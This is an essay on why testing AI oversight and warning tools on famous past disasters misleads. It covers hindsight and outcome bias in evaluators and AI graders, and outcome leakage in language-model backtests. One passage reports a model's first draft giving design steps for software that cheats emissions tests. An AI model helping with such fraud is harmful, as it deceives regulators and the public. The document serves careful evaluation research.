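# Why evaluating AI oversight tools on famous historical failures misleads

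## The argument that an AI tool would have caught a past disaster

An AI oversight tool is an AI system meant to warn people that a decision, project or institution is heading for failure. Intelligence agencies want tools that watch troop movements, news reports and satellite images for signs of a coming war or coup. Some engineers have designed systems that halt a project when it breaks a safety rule. Other tools are only proposals. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a service that would let anyone ask a question about the future and get a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction.

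One common way to evaluate an AI oversight tool is the retrospective case test, in which someone gives the tool the record of a past case with a known outcome, usually a famous disaster, and checks whether it would have given a warning. Success is normally weak evidence that the tool would catch the next disaster, although it sounds convincing. In many published versions, nobody runs the tool at all, and the writer just describes the disaster and the software and imagines what the software would have done.

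### Manda Bay, Iraq, Dieselgate and Mosul

Before dawn on 5 January 2020, 30 to 40 al-Shabaab militants attacked a US base and airfield at Manda Bay, on the Kenyan coast. They killed three Americans and destroyed six aircraft. Primer, which sells text-analysis software to intelligence agencies and the military, later used the attack to explain its product. According to Primer's *How AI could have prevented the Manda Bay attack* (2024), analysts had three vague reports: one of a possible attack on an airfield in Kenya, one that flagged Lamu County, and one of a threat to United Nations aircraft. Primer argued that software could have grouped the three and put Lamu County on a map, which would have shown only two airfields there, one commercial and one American. No UN aircraft were based nearby, which suggests that the source had mistaken American planes for UN ones. Primer concluded that the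 attack "might have been prevented" if someone had made these connections earlier.

The account draws on a talk by General Stephen Townsend, who commanded US forces in Africa at the time of the attack and later became an adviser to Primer. He had already urged the Pentagon, in *As DOD selects its AI use cases* (2024), to adopt AI for early warning. Primer did not report running its software on the files as they stood in December 2019, or say how many other reports reached analysts that month.

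Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but nobody found any. *What AI Can*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief a month after the war's twentieth anniversary, asked how the analysis would have differed with modern tools. Without testing either claim, it said that pattern-finding software "would have helped the IC [intelligence community] tremendously" and that image recognition might have correctly identified the vehicle that Colin Powell presented to the UN as a mobile biological laboratory.

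They also conceded that AI answers the questions people put to it, which somewhat weakens their case. In the official estimate, they wrote, the agencies asked what evidence there was that Iraq had the weapons, when the right question was how confident anyone was. A tool given the agencies' question might have found more material for the wrong answer. Because the failure in Iraq was a false alarm, a tool would have had to cast doubt on a warning, whereas at Manda Bay it would have had to raise one.

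The Dieselgate demonstration at least involved running a model. Dieselgate is the scandal over Volkswagen's use of software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a language model's draft answer and projects chains of events that could follow if somebody acted on it. It then estimates how these events would affect different groups of people, and the model revises its answer accordingly.

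To show that the projections could match real outcomes, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt from an imaginary head of an automotive engineering team whose new cars meet the emissions standard only under controlled conditions. The manager is considering software that would detect a test and adjust the engine during it, and wants help with the design. The researchers left out the year and any historical names or symbols so that the model would not simply retrieve the history. The first draft of the answer gave steps for building the software and offered further detail. The simulator projected an investigation by the authorities and a public outcry, and the rewritten answer advised strongly against the plan on legal and reputational grounds.

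This is one case with no control. The researchers could have run a similar prompt about a legitimate change to engine software to see whether the simulator also produced investigators and angry crowds. The prompt also reveals the danger by describing the cheating in plain words. A regulator overseeing Volkswagen had no such message, and the hard part was discovering that the software existed. The model may also have recognised so famous a story even with the names left out. The researchers did call the case study qualitative, and they based their main claims on comparisons over several sets of 100 safety prompts.

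Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reached the opposite conclusion about another disaster. "Today's AI would not have saved Mosul," they wrote. When the Islamic State group (ISIS) advanced on the Iraqi city in 2014, US commanders expected Iraqi forces to repel its few thousand fighters. But the Iraqi rolls included "ghost soldiers", men who kept half their pay and never reported for duty. Solly and Tarshish reasoned that an algorithm given false troop numbers would have produced a false estimate.

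Like Primer, they pick one disaster, take its cause as known, and ask whether a feature of AI fits that cause. It would be easy to swap the verdicts. An enthusiast could write that a tool comparing payrolls with attendance records would have exposed the ghost soldiers within a week. A sceptic could write that at Manda Bay the crucial report named the wrong organisation's aircraft, and that bad data defeats any algorithm. The method gives no way to tell which of them is right. It may also matter that both articles recommend roughly what their writers offer. Primer sells software for joining up reports, and Solly and Tarshish founded a consultancy that does research on supporting human decisions.

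Even within one case, an AI tool's answer can change with the evidence it is given. Gadzinski and Liuzzi studied whether ChatGPT could detect fraud at private cryptocurrency exchanges such as FTX, which collapsed in 2022. According to the summary in the International University of Monaco's *Congratulations to Drs. Gregory Gadzinski and Vito Liuzzi*, ChatGPT on its own did no better than informed people, and its accuracy rose when the researchers gave it substantiated evidence. An evaluator who assembles the evidence after the collapse therefore has much control over the result.

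### Why people reach for famous failures

There are sensible reasons for using these cases, and the most practical is that disasters are conveniently well documented. Investigators collect the messages, interview the witnesses and set out a cause, while few people compile a comparable record of a project that went well. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, takes some of its cases from official safety investigations. The model under test is given only a factual layer of each report. The test items are written by an AI agent that has read the whole report, including the investigators' analysis, and is instructed to begin by finding the official probable cause.

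Disasters are also rare. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study for the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Alan Turing Institute, compares forecasting wars and coups with forecasting the weather. Cyclones are an extension of ordinary storms, which meteorologists understand well, but the causes of rare political events are far less regular. Most conflict datasets held a few dozen entries, while the researchers wanted tens of thousands. A developer who doesn't test a tool on past disasters may have to wait years for a new one.

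The same study opens with the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show how much harm a missed warning can cause. This is a fair use of a famous failure, because readers already know the stakes and the study does not use the example to claim anything about what a tool would have done. Balakrishnan and colleagues found no system, as of April 2025, that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints.

Other writers go further, because a well-known story persuades people more than a table of error rates does. In Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), Woolley and McConnell proposed an AI "Chief Skeptic" and described how it would have handled the *Challenger* launch, the Bay of Pigs, Kodak, the Iraq War and the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. They wrote that it "would have systematically dismantled the case for WMD" in Iraq. *Harness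 as an Asset* (2026) uses *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue for software that rejects any work that breaks a fixed rule. Neither proposal includes a test on the disasters it names. Mark Bailey was more careful in HSToday's *A 9/11 Retrospective*, writing that AI "might have tilted the odds" but that no technology could have guaranteed that the attacks would be prevented.

### The argument in four premises

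Most of these demonstrations leave the larger part of their reasoning unstated. To conclude that a tool would have prevented a disaster, and that it would be worth having for the next one, a person has to accept four things:

1. From the information available then, the tool would have identified the danger.
2. The tool would not also have flagged many undertakings that ended well.
3. The tool would have found the danger among everything else that people had before them.
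4. Those in charge would have acted on the warning, and acting would have averted the loss.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 concerns cases where nothing went wrong, such as bases that nobody attacked and launches that went safely. Premise 3 concerns the one case that did go wrong, and the many other reports, worries and deadlines that the same people were dealing with that week.

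The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

Two official inquiries give mixed support to the premises of the Manda Bay story. The investigator quoted in U.S. Africa Command's *Consolidated Summary of Approved Findings, Recommendations and Action* (2020) gave only qualified support to the premise that the danger could have been identified. He wrote that it was "discernible in hindsight" that better intelligence sharing and a closer look at one December report might have led to stronger protection. But he found the threat information "not compelling enough" to overcome the complacency at the base.

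The U.S. Army's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021), led by General Paul Funk, gives real support to Primer on the first premise. Funk's team found eight relevant reports from before the day of the attack and judged that together they indicated a growing threat. He named inadequate analysis as the most material factor in leaders' poor understanding of that threat. But Funk's team, too, read the reports knowing that the attack had happened.

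The second and third premises are weaker, and the strongest evidence against them comes from Townsend himself. Baldor (2022), in *Pentagon spokesman John Kirby holds briefing on failures*, quoted him as saying of warnings of al-Shabaab attacks, "We get these every day. Most of them never happen." Software that groups vague reports by county and target would have had plenty to group for other counties and targets too. Primer gave no figure for how many other bases its software would have flagged in 2019.

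Manda Bay was also already under a general warning. Since 2017, US forces in Kenya had been at Force Protection Condition Charlie, an alert level used when terrorist action against personnel or facilities is likely. But nobody had attacked the base in its sixteen years, and its staff still went to the village and the beach. Bailey raised the same difficulty about 9/11, saying that an over-sensitive system could have overwhelmed analysts with thousands of harmless anomalies.

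The officers who studied the attack disagreed about whether action would have averted the loss. The first investigator thought that several measures, including better intelligence sharing, could have prevented it. But he also found that the attackers would have succeeded even if every planned fence and clearance project had been complete. Funk would say only that the measures might have deterred the attack or limited the damage, not that any of them could have prevented it. In his 2020 ruling on the first investigation, Townsend found that leaders' flawed picture of the threat had contributed directly, but that the weaknesses in analysing and sharing intelligence "did not contribute to the successful attack". That ruling is hard to reconcile with the blog post published four years later.

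Primer's argument has some merit. Infantry reinforcements reached the base almost immediately after the attack, so the command could move fast when it was convinced. A warning strong enough to bring those soldiers a week earlier might well have saved lives. But the demonstration doesn't show whether three vague reports on a map would have been strong enough.

### Measures and dates

Testing the premises requires counts from many cases. Suppose a tool monitors 200 projects, of which 10 fail and 190 succeed. It flags 8 of the failures and 38 of the successes. Four measures describe the tool's performance and its setting.

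| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of real failures for which the tool warns | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of cases that ended well for which the tool warns all the same | 38 of 190, or 20% |
| Base rate | How common failure is among all the cases the tool would watch | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of the tool's warnings that are right | 8 of 46, or 17% |

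Testing an AI tool on a single past disaster can show that it would have caught that one case, but not how often it would raise false alarms about projects that didn't fail. A tool that warned about every project would do just as well on this test.

Some tools give a probability instead of a plain warning. These are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better. Suppose a careful tool gives three projects failure probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first project fails. Its squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.05. An alarmist tool that gives 0.99 to all three scores about 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 0.5 every time. But an evaluator who looked only at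 the failed project would wrongly prefer the alarmist tool, because it scores 0.0001 there and the careful tool scores 0.04.

The as-of date is the past date whose state of knowledge a test tries to recreate. For Manda Bay, it might be 4 January 2020, the day before the attack. A backtest scores a forecaster on past events as if it were forecasting from an earlier as-of date. Investors have long tested trading rules this way, and a rule written as a formula contains no record of what the market did next. But a language model may have learned about anything that happened before its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu describe a growing body of research that backtests language models on periods their training data already cover. A model with a training cutoff in 2025, given the Manda Bay files and an as-of date of 4 January 2020, may have learned from news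 reports of the attack, both inquiries and Primer's blog post.

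## How knowing the outcome biases the people who build and grade the test

Even if a model had learned nothing about the attack on Manda Bay, the people testing it would know what happened. They would choose its documents, write its question and grade its answer with the attack in mind. This can lead to hindsight bias and outcome bias, which are easy to confuse.

Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

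Outcome bias and hindsight bias can occur separately. Suppose a surgeon operates and the patient dies. One reviewer accepts the hospital's figure of a 2 per cent risk of death but marks the surgeon down because the patient died, which is outcome bias without hindsight bias. Another reviewer, who has only the case notes, insists that anyone could have seen a 20 per cent risk, although people who read the same notes without knowing about the death put it at 5 per cent. This second reviewer shows hindsight bias but not outcome bias, still approving of the operation because the patient would have died within months without it.

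Both errors can make an oversight tool look better than it is. Hindsight bias makes the danger look easy to spot in the old documents. Outcome bias makes the people who missed it look careless, and can make a poor warning look good because a disaster followed.

### How much the outcome changes people's judgement

Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as fact, so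 three of the four sentences were false.

Students who read no outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment he told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the increase was still 9.2 points.

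The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One line of the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 if they had read that the British won, but at 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons.

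The wider literature supports a real but modest effect. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, reviewed two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. The earlier one found a small effect, and the later one found an effect between small and medium, conventionally about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. These averages may understate the bias for famous disasters, which are usually both surprising and bad. Gordon cites several experiments in which the bias was stronger for surprising outcomes and for bad ones.

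Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias in 1988. They described hypothetical decisions and their results, then asked people to rate the decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The description gives the operation's risk of death, so readers don't have to estimate it. The physician operates, and the patient either recovers or dies.

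*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a replication of this case. People rated the physician's decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The stated risk of death was 8 per cent in the version where the operation succeeded and 2 per cent in the version where the patient died, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating. The death made them less approving, but on average they still considered the decision correct.

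### The flood experiment

A modest shift in probability can reverse a verdict that depends on a threshold. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this with 76 Stanford students, who listened to a half-hour recording with slides. In the case they heard, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when the river was usually frozen and carried no boats. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris jammed under it and threatened a flood.

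An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring an operator was worthwhile if the chance of a preventable flood in any year was above 10 per cent. Kamin and Rachlinski gave every group this rule.

One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before the first winter, and 24 per cent (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator. A second group heard almost identical testimony as jurors, after a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision, "not as of now", but 57.7 per cent (15 of 26) held the city responsible.

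A third group heard the trial with extra instructions. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. In this group, 56 per cent (14 of 25) held the city responsible, almost the same share as without these instructions.

With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point benefit from the extra instructions. The setting may also have contributed to the main result, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to assign blame. But the difference between 24 and 57 per cent is large. Most of the jurors condemned a choice that three-quarters of the planners had made on the same evidence. Anyone who reads the Manda Bay files today already knows the outcome, as the jurors did.

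### Where the outcome enters a retrospective case test

The evaluator's knowledge of the outcome first affects which documents go into the test. Many reports must have reached analysts in December 2019, and an evaluator who knows about Manda Bay will naturally keep the ones about Kenya, airfields and al-Shabaab. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that this selection will feel to the evaluator like ordinary good judgement.

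Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, calls the problem "briefing-selection leakage". Leakage means that information from after the as-of date reaches the tool. Here, every fact in the briefing comes from before that date, but the writer chose the facts because of what happened later.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), which tested ten language models on medical diagnosis, suggests how much it can help to select evidence from a completed case. The models were right 33.1 per cent of the time when they had to seek out three pieces of evidence without seeing the rest of the case, and 73.5 per cent of the time when they picked the evidence from the completed case with the diagnosis still hidden. Primer's account of Manda Bay also rests on three reports, which somebody picked after the attack.

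Deleting the words that reveal the outcome may not remove hindsight from a file like this. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the case descriptions used in medical benchmarks with the records that existed when the patient arrived. Language models reached the diagnosis much more easily from the benchmark descriptions. But when the researchers deleted diagnosis terms from the summaries and retrained a simple text classifier, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They also found that hindsight in the text inflated scores more than it changed the ranking of the systems. A file written with hindsight might therefore still show which of two oversight tools is better, while exaggerating how good both are.

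The as-of date can give away part of the answer too. An evaluator who chooses 4 January 2020 has picked out the one day that mattered, which nobody at the base could have done. A date in November would leave out the December report that the first investigator later singled out. An evaluator who picks a date because all the important evidence had arrived by then is using hindsight, even though every document is authentic.

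The wording of the question can also reveal the outcome. "Is the airfield at Manda Bay at risk of attack?" names both the place and the danger. An officer on duty that week would have asked something closer to "What should worry us in East Africa this month?" Sun and colleagues' Dieselgate prompt revealed even more, because it described the cheating.

A tool that answers the broader question might list a dozen threats. If the evaluator decides only after reading the list that any mention of a Kenyan base counts as a warning, the tool will pass even if that mention comes ninth. Ghosh's study shows how such a result could look like foresight. In the study, an AI model played the departments and board of a technology company from 1990 onwards, and the same model then judged each decision against what really happened.

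In the most fully recorded run, the memos from five of the six historical periods mentioned the development that the judge later called decisive, such as search ranking based on clicks in 1996. But three departments had each made two proposals per period, along with ideas for later research, so the judge had many candidates to choose from. In all 24 historical periods across four runs, the judge rated the company's recognition of the coming change above its choice of where to build. Ghosh takes this as a sign that the simulated company saw more than it acted on, but part of the gap could equally come from the judge knowing which idea to look for.

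Vague answers leave a grader the most freedom. Suppose a tool receives the Manda Bay file and produces this invented answer: "Security at partner facilities on the Kenyan coast may worsen in the near term. Commanders should consider reviewing protective measures." The evaluator's rule is that an answer passes if it implies at least a 20 per cent chance of an attack on the base within a month. Two graders might read it like this:

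| | Grader who knows about the attack | Grader who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Manda Bay is on the Kenyan coast | Several ports and camps are on the Kenyan coast |
| Time | The attack came the next morning | "Near term" could mean a week or a year |
| Event | "Worsen" refers to an assault | "Worsen" could refer to theft or protests |
| Implied chance of an attack | 40% | 5% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

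Both graders can be honest and still score the tool very differently. As a Brier score for this one case, the first grader's reading would give the tool 0.36, and the second's would give it about 0.90, which is much worse. The tool's answer would also have fit an attack on a different coastal base, and if January had passed without an attack, nobody could have shown that the answer was wrong.

### Language models as graders

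Developers often use one language model to grade another's output because it is cheaper than paying people. The evidence so far on whether such graders share these biases is mostly indirect.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes how to test a model for hindsight bias. The researchers ask a model to estimate how independent evaluators would judge some quantity, then repeat the question with the true value included, which the evaluators don't know. If the model's estimate moves towards the true value, it shows hindsight bias. According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), when Almeida and colleagues (2024) used language models to repeat a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility, the effects were much larger than in people.

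Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closer to outcome bias. Eleven language models each read the record of an agent that had chosen the more reliable of two pieces of software, only for the one it chose to fail by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with a full log of how reliable both pieces of software were, and chose one for the next run. These fresh sessions picked the less reliable one 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

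Much of this effect came from cases where the log didn't include whether failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably be evidence of a new fault. The effect was clear in six of the models and small or absent in the other five. A lucky success by the worse software had no comparable effect.

Graders that score reasoning have a related weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes "fallacy oversight" in the catalogue of biases it applies to AI judges, in which a judge overlooks faulty steps and considers only whether the final result is correct. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026) guards against this by removing the final answer before an AI judge scores the reasoning.

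These experiments give developers good reason to test an AI grader by showing it the same warnings with and without the outcome, although none of them had a model grade a warning about a failing project.

### Whether evaluators can correct for the bias

Evaluators who know the outcome can reduce its influence somewhat by thinking about how else events might have turned out, or by fixing the criteria before they read any answers. Simply warning them about the bias does not help. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier experiments in which researchers had alerted people to the bias, urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, all without success. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reported that people briefed on such biases could not overcome them, and compared the biases to optical illusions.

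Kamin and Rachlinski describe experiments in which considering other outcomes reduced hindsight bias, though it did not eliminate it. Participants in those experiments had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported those outcomes. The jurors in the flood case only had to imagine alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed. An evaluator could require each grader to write down three ways January 2020 could have passed without an attack.

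Language models show a similar pattern. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew before the outcome, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. A different instruction, which used the same wording after success and failure and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent. Neither change met the study's preset standard for reducing harm in every model.

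Setting the criteria in advance stops an evaluator from adjusting them to suit the answer. It also avoids relying on memory, which hindsight distorts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict how likely various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union were. When later asked to recall their predictions, people overstated the probabilities they had given to things they believed had happened.

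But the bias also appeared in the flood experiment, where everyone had the same 10 per cent rule but compared it with their own estimates of the probability. Some participants may have reached a verdict first and then chosen a number to fit. Among those who favoured hiring the operator or held the city responsible, the average estimate was 15.9 per cent before the flood and 17.8 per cent after it, which is not a significant difference.

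A criterion therefore works best when it leaves the grader nothing to estimate. The evaluator could require the tool to name the base and give a numerical probability of at least 20 per cent for an attack within 30 days. Both graders would then fail the vague answer about the Kenyan coast. This doesn't help if someone who knows the outcome writes a criterion that is easy to meet, such as any mention of Lamu County.

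Hiding the outcome from everyone who builds or grades the test would remove the source of the bias. One objection is that an outcome can be real evidence about the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, says courts have failed to consider this possibility systematically. Suppose an analyst thinks a base is equally likely to face a 5 per cent or a 30 per cent risk of attack, which averages to 17.5 per cent. If an attack then happens, the higher figure becomes much more plausible, and the analyst should raise the estimate to about 26 per cent. The new estimate of the earlier risk is sound, but it relies on information from the attack, which a tool working beforehand could not have used and should get no credit for.

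Gordon describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence officers that hides the outcome in this way. Cadets receive reports very similar to those available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, changed just enough to disguise their origin. They then estimate the likelihood of an attack. Israelis widely regard the failure to foresee that war as a gross intelligence failure, and officers study it routinely. Yet former members of the intelligence corps told Gordon that the cadets fail to predict the attack year after year. This is an anecdote without published figures, but it suggests that much of the evidence that now looks decisive did not look that way before the war.

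## How the AI model itself already knows the outcome

Even if an evaluator hides the attack on Manda Bay from everyone who builds and grades a test, the tool's training data might still describe it. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a vast collection of text, much of it written after the events it describes. That text probably doesn't include the evaluator's exact question, but even an article on base security that mentions the attack in passing could reveal the outcome.

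*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces this kind of leakage to later events, which both settle the right answer to the test question and shape what people write afterwards. A model trained on that writing picks up information about the answer even if the question itself is not in the training data, so searching the data for the question would not reveal the leak. A tool with a search engine can also find later text while it works.

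*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example involving Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent the next day. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. If an evaluator had shown the model the original headline and asked for a forecast, it would probably have been right, but nobody could have told whether the headline had influenced the answer.

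Models can also recognise a case from its details. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, described 675 late-stage cancer trials to four current models, leaving out each trial's title and registry number. The models still returned the exact eight-digit registry number for between 43 and 69 per cent of the trials. Nobody could work out a registry number from a trial's design, so the models must have seen these trials before. This gives good reason to doubt that leaving out the names stopped Sun and colleagues' model from recognising Dieselgate.

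### Telling a model to ignore what it learned later

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only knowledge available before a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, using a date of 1 January 2023 and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers to 201 of the questions were known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have learned them. The answers to the other 276 became known after the latest cutoff, so no model could have.

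Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The instruction closed 48 per cent of that gap overall, with 91 per cent closed for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that the instruction works less well on events such as elections because so many people write about them. If so, it will work worst on wars, attacks and scandals.

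The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step, and had another model check the written reasoning for facts from after January 2023. Models trained specifically to reason produced text that passed this check 98.8 per cent of the time. Yet with the instruction in place, their remaining gap was 0.097 Brier points, compared with 0.067 for the other models. The check was reasonably sound, since human readers agreed with it on 94 per cent of a sample of 36.

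One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested a starting point of 10 to 20 per cent, and then answered 4 per cent. No ceasefire came. A careful person could also have answered 4 per cent, so the answer proves little by itself. But an evaluator who read the reasoning could not have told whether knowledge of the outcome had lowered the figure from 10 per cent to 4.

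This limits any method that looks for leakage in a model's explanations. In an earlier paper, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), Zhang and Stadie split a model's stated reasons into separate claims, date each claim and estimate how much it influenced the answer. This can expose a claim about something that had not yet happened, but not knowledge the model used without writing it down. They also describe a system that checks claims as the model works, but concede that it only blocks leaked information without removing it from the model.

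### What scores before and after the cutoff can show

The 52 per cent figure comes from comparing scores before and after the training cutoffs, and Zhang and Stadie prove that such a comparison cannot measure leakage. A model may do better on older questions because it remembers the answers, but also because its legitimate background knowledge was more up to date then, an effect they call recency.

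To show how misleading recency can be, researchers scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to a crowd of human forecasters. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four models had memorized answers.

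The proof relies on the fact that an evaluator can't see the model's honest score, which is the score it would have got without leakage. On questions from before the cutoff, the evaluator sees only the score after any leakage has improved it. Suppose that score averages 0.11, where lower is better. If the honest score would also have been 0.11, nothing leaked. If it would have been 0.24, leakage improved it by 0.13. In principle, the honest score could be as bad as 1, the worst possible, and leakage could have improved it by 0.89. The evaluator would see identical results in all these cases, and adding more questions would only make the 0.11 more precise. A model with equal scores before and after its cutoff may therefore still have benefited from leakage.

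Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were simply harder and found almost no difference. Metaculus users, judged on their forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. But people answering a question in 2025 had the news of 2025, while a model that obeyed the instruction would have had to forecast from January 2023. That is at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones. Even an obedient model might have done worse on the later group, so some of the remaining 52 per cent may come from the longer horizon rather than from knowledge of the outcomes.

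Their cross-model check is stronger. It uses questions settled in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's September cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff around the end of the year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Difficulty cannot explain the gap, because both models answered the same questions. General ability cannot explain it either, because DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions settled after both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21).

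The check doesn't show whether DeepSeek had memorized the outcomes or just had more information about the weeks before them, so it's unclear how much of the 52 per cent came from memorized outcomes. Polls from October 2024, for example, would help a model forecast a November election without giving away the result. This distinction hardly matters for a retrospective case test, because the instruction ruled out both kinds of information. The check is good evidence that an instruction doesn't limit a model to information from before its as-of date, although it covers only two models and has no reported margin of error.

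Fezzi made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. On the main set of trials, which both models could have read about, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 84. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, the scores fell to 72 and 65.

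Claude's training data run to June 2026, so it could have learned how 93 of those later trials ended, while GPT-5.5 could not. Claude led by only 1 point on those 93 trials, but by 24 points on the 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have known. If memory explained the results, Claude's lead should have been biggest on the 93. Only 9 of the 43 had stopped early, so the 24-point lead is probably partly luck. Still, the result suggests that a model doesn't necessarily learn an outcome just because it came before the training cutoff. Fezzi notes that training data contain little about the last months before a cutoff. The end of a single cancer trial also gets much less coverage than a presidential election.

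### How much a faint memory is worth

Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a model's forecast. Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for the improvement, assuming that recall moves the forecast part of the way towards what happened.

Let *h* be the honest forecast, the one the model would make from information available at the as-of date. Let *Y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If recall covers a share *w* of the distance between them, the model's actual forecast is

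(1 − *w*)·*h* + *w*·*Y*

When *w* is 0, recall has no effect, and when *w* is 1, the model just repeats the outcome. The error that remains is (1 − *w*) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so if the honest score is *b*₀, the actual score is (1 − *w*)²·*b*₀. The improvement due to leakage is the difference between the two:

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²·*b*₀ = *b*₀·*w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model that doesn't recall the outcome would give a disaster a probability of 0.1, and the disaster happened. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.9², or 0.81. If recall moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 0.55, the score falls to 0.45², or about 0.20. This is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. Recall that moves the forecast only 30 per cent of the way to certainty still brings 51 per cent of that improvement.

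The size of the benefit also depends on how surprising the outcome was:

| Case | Honest forecast | Honest score | Forecast with half recall | New score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure that few expected | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.6075 |
| A failure that most people expected | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| A project that ended well, as expected | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

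The same degree of recall is worth 81 times as much for the unexpected failure as for either of the other cases.

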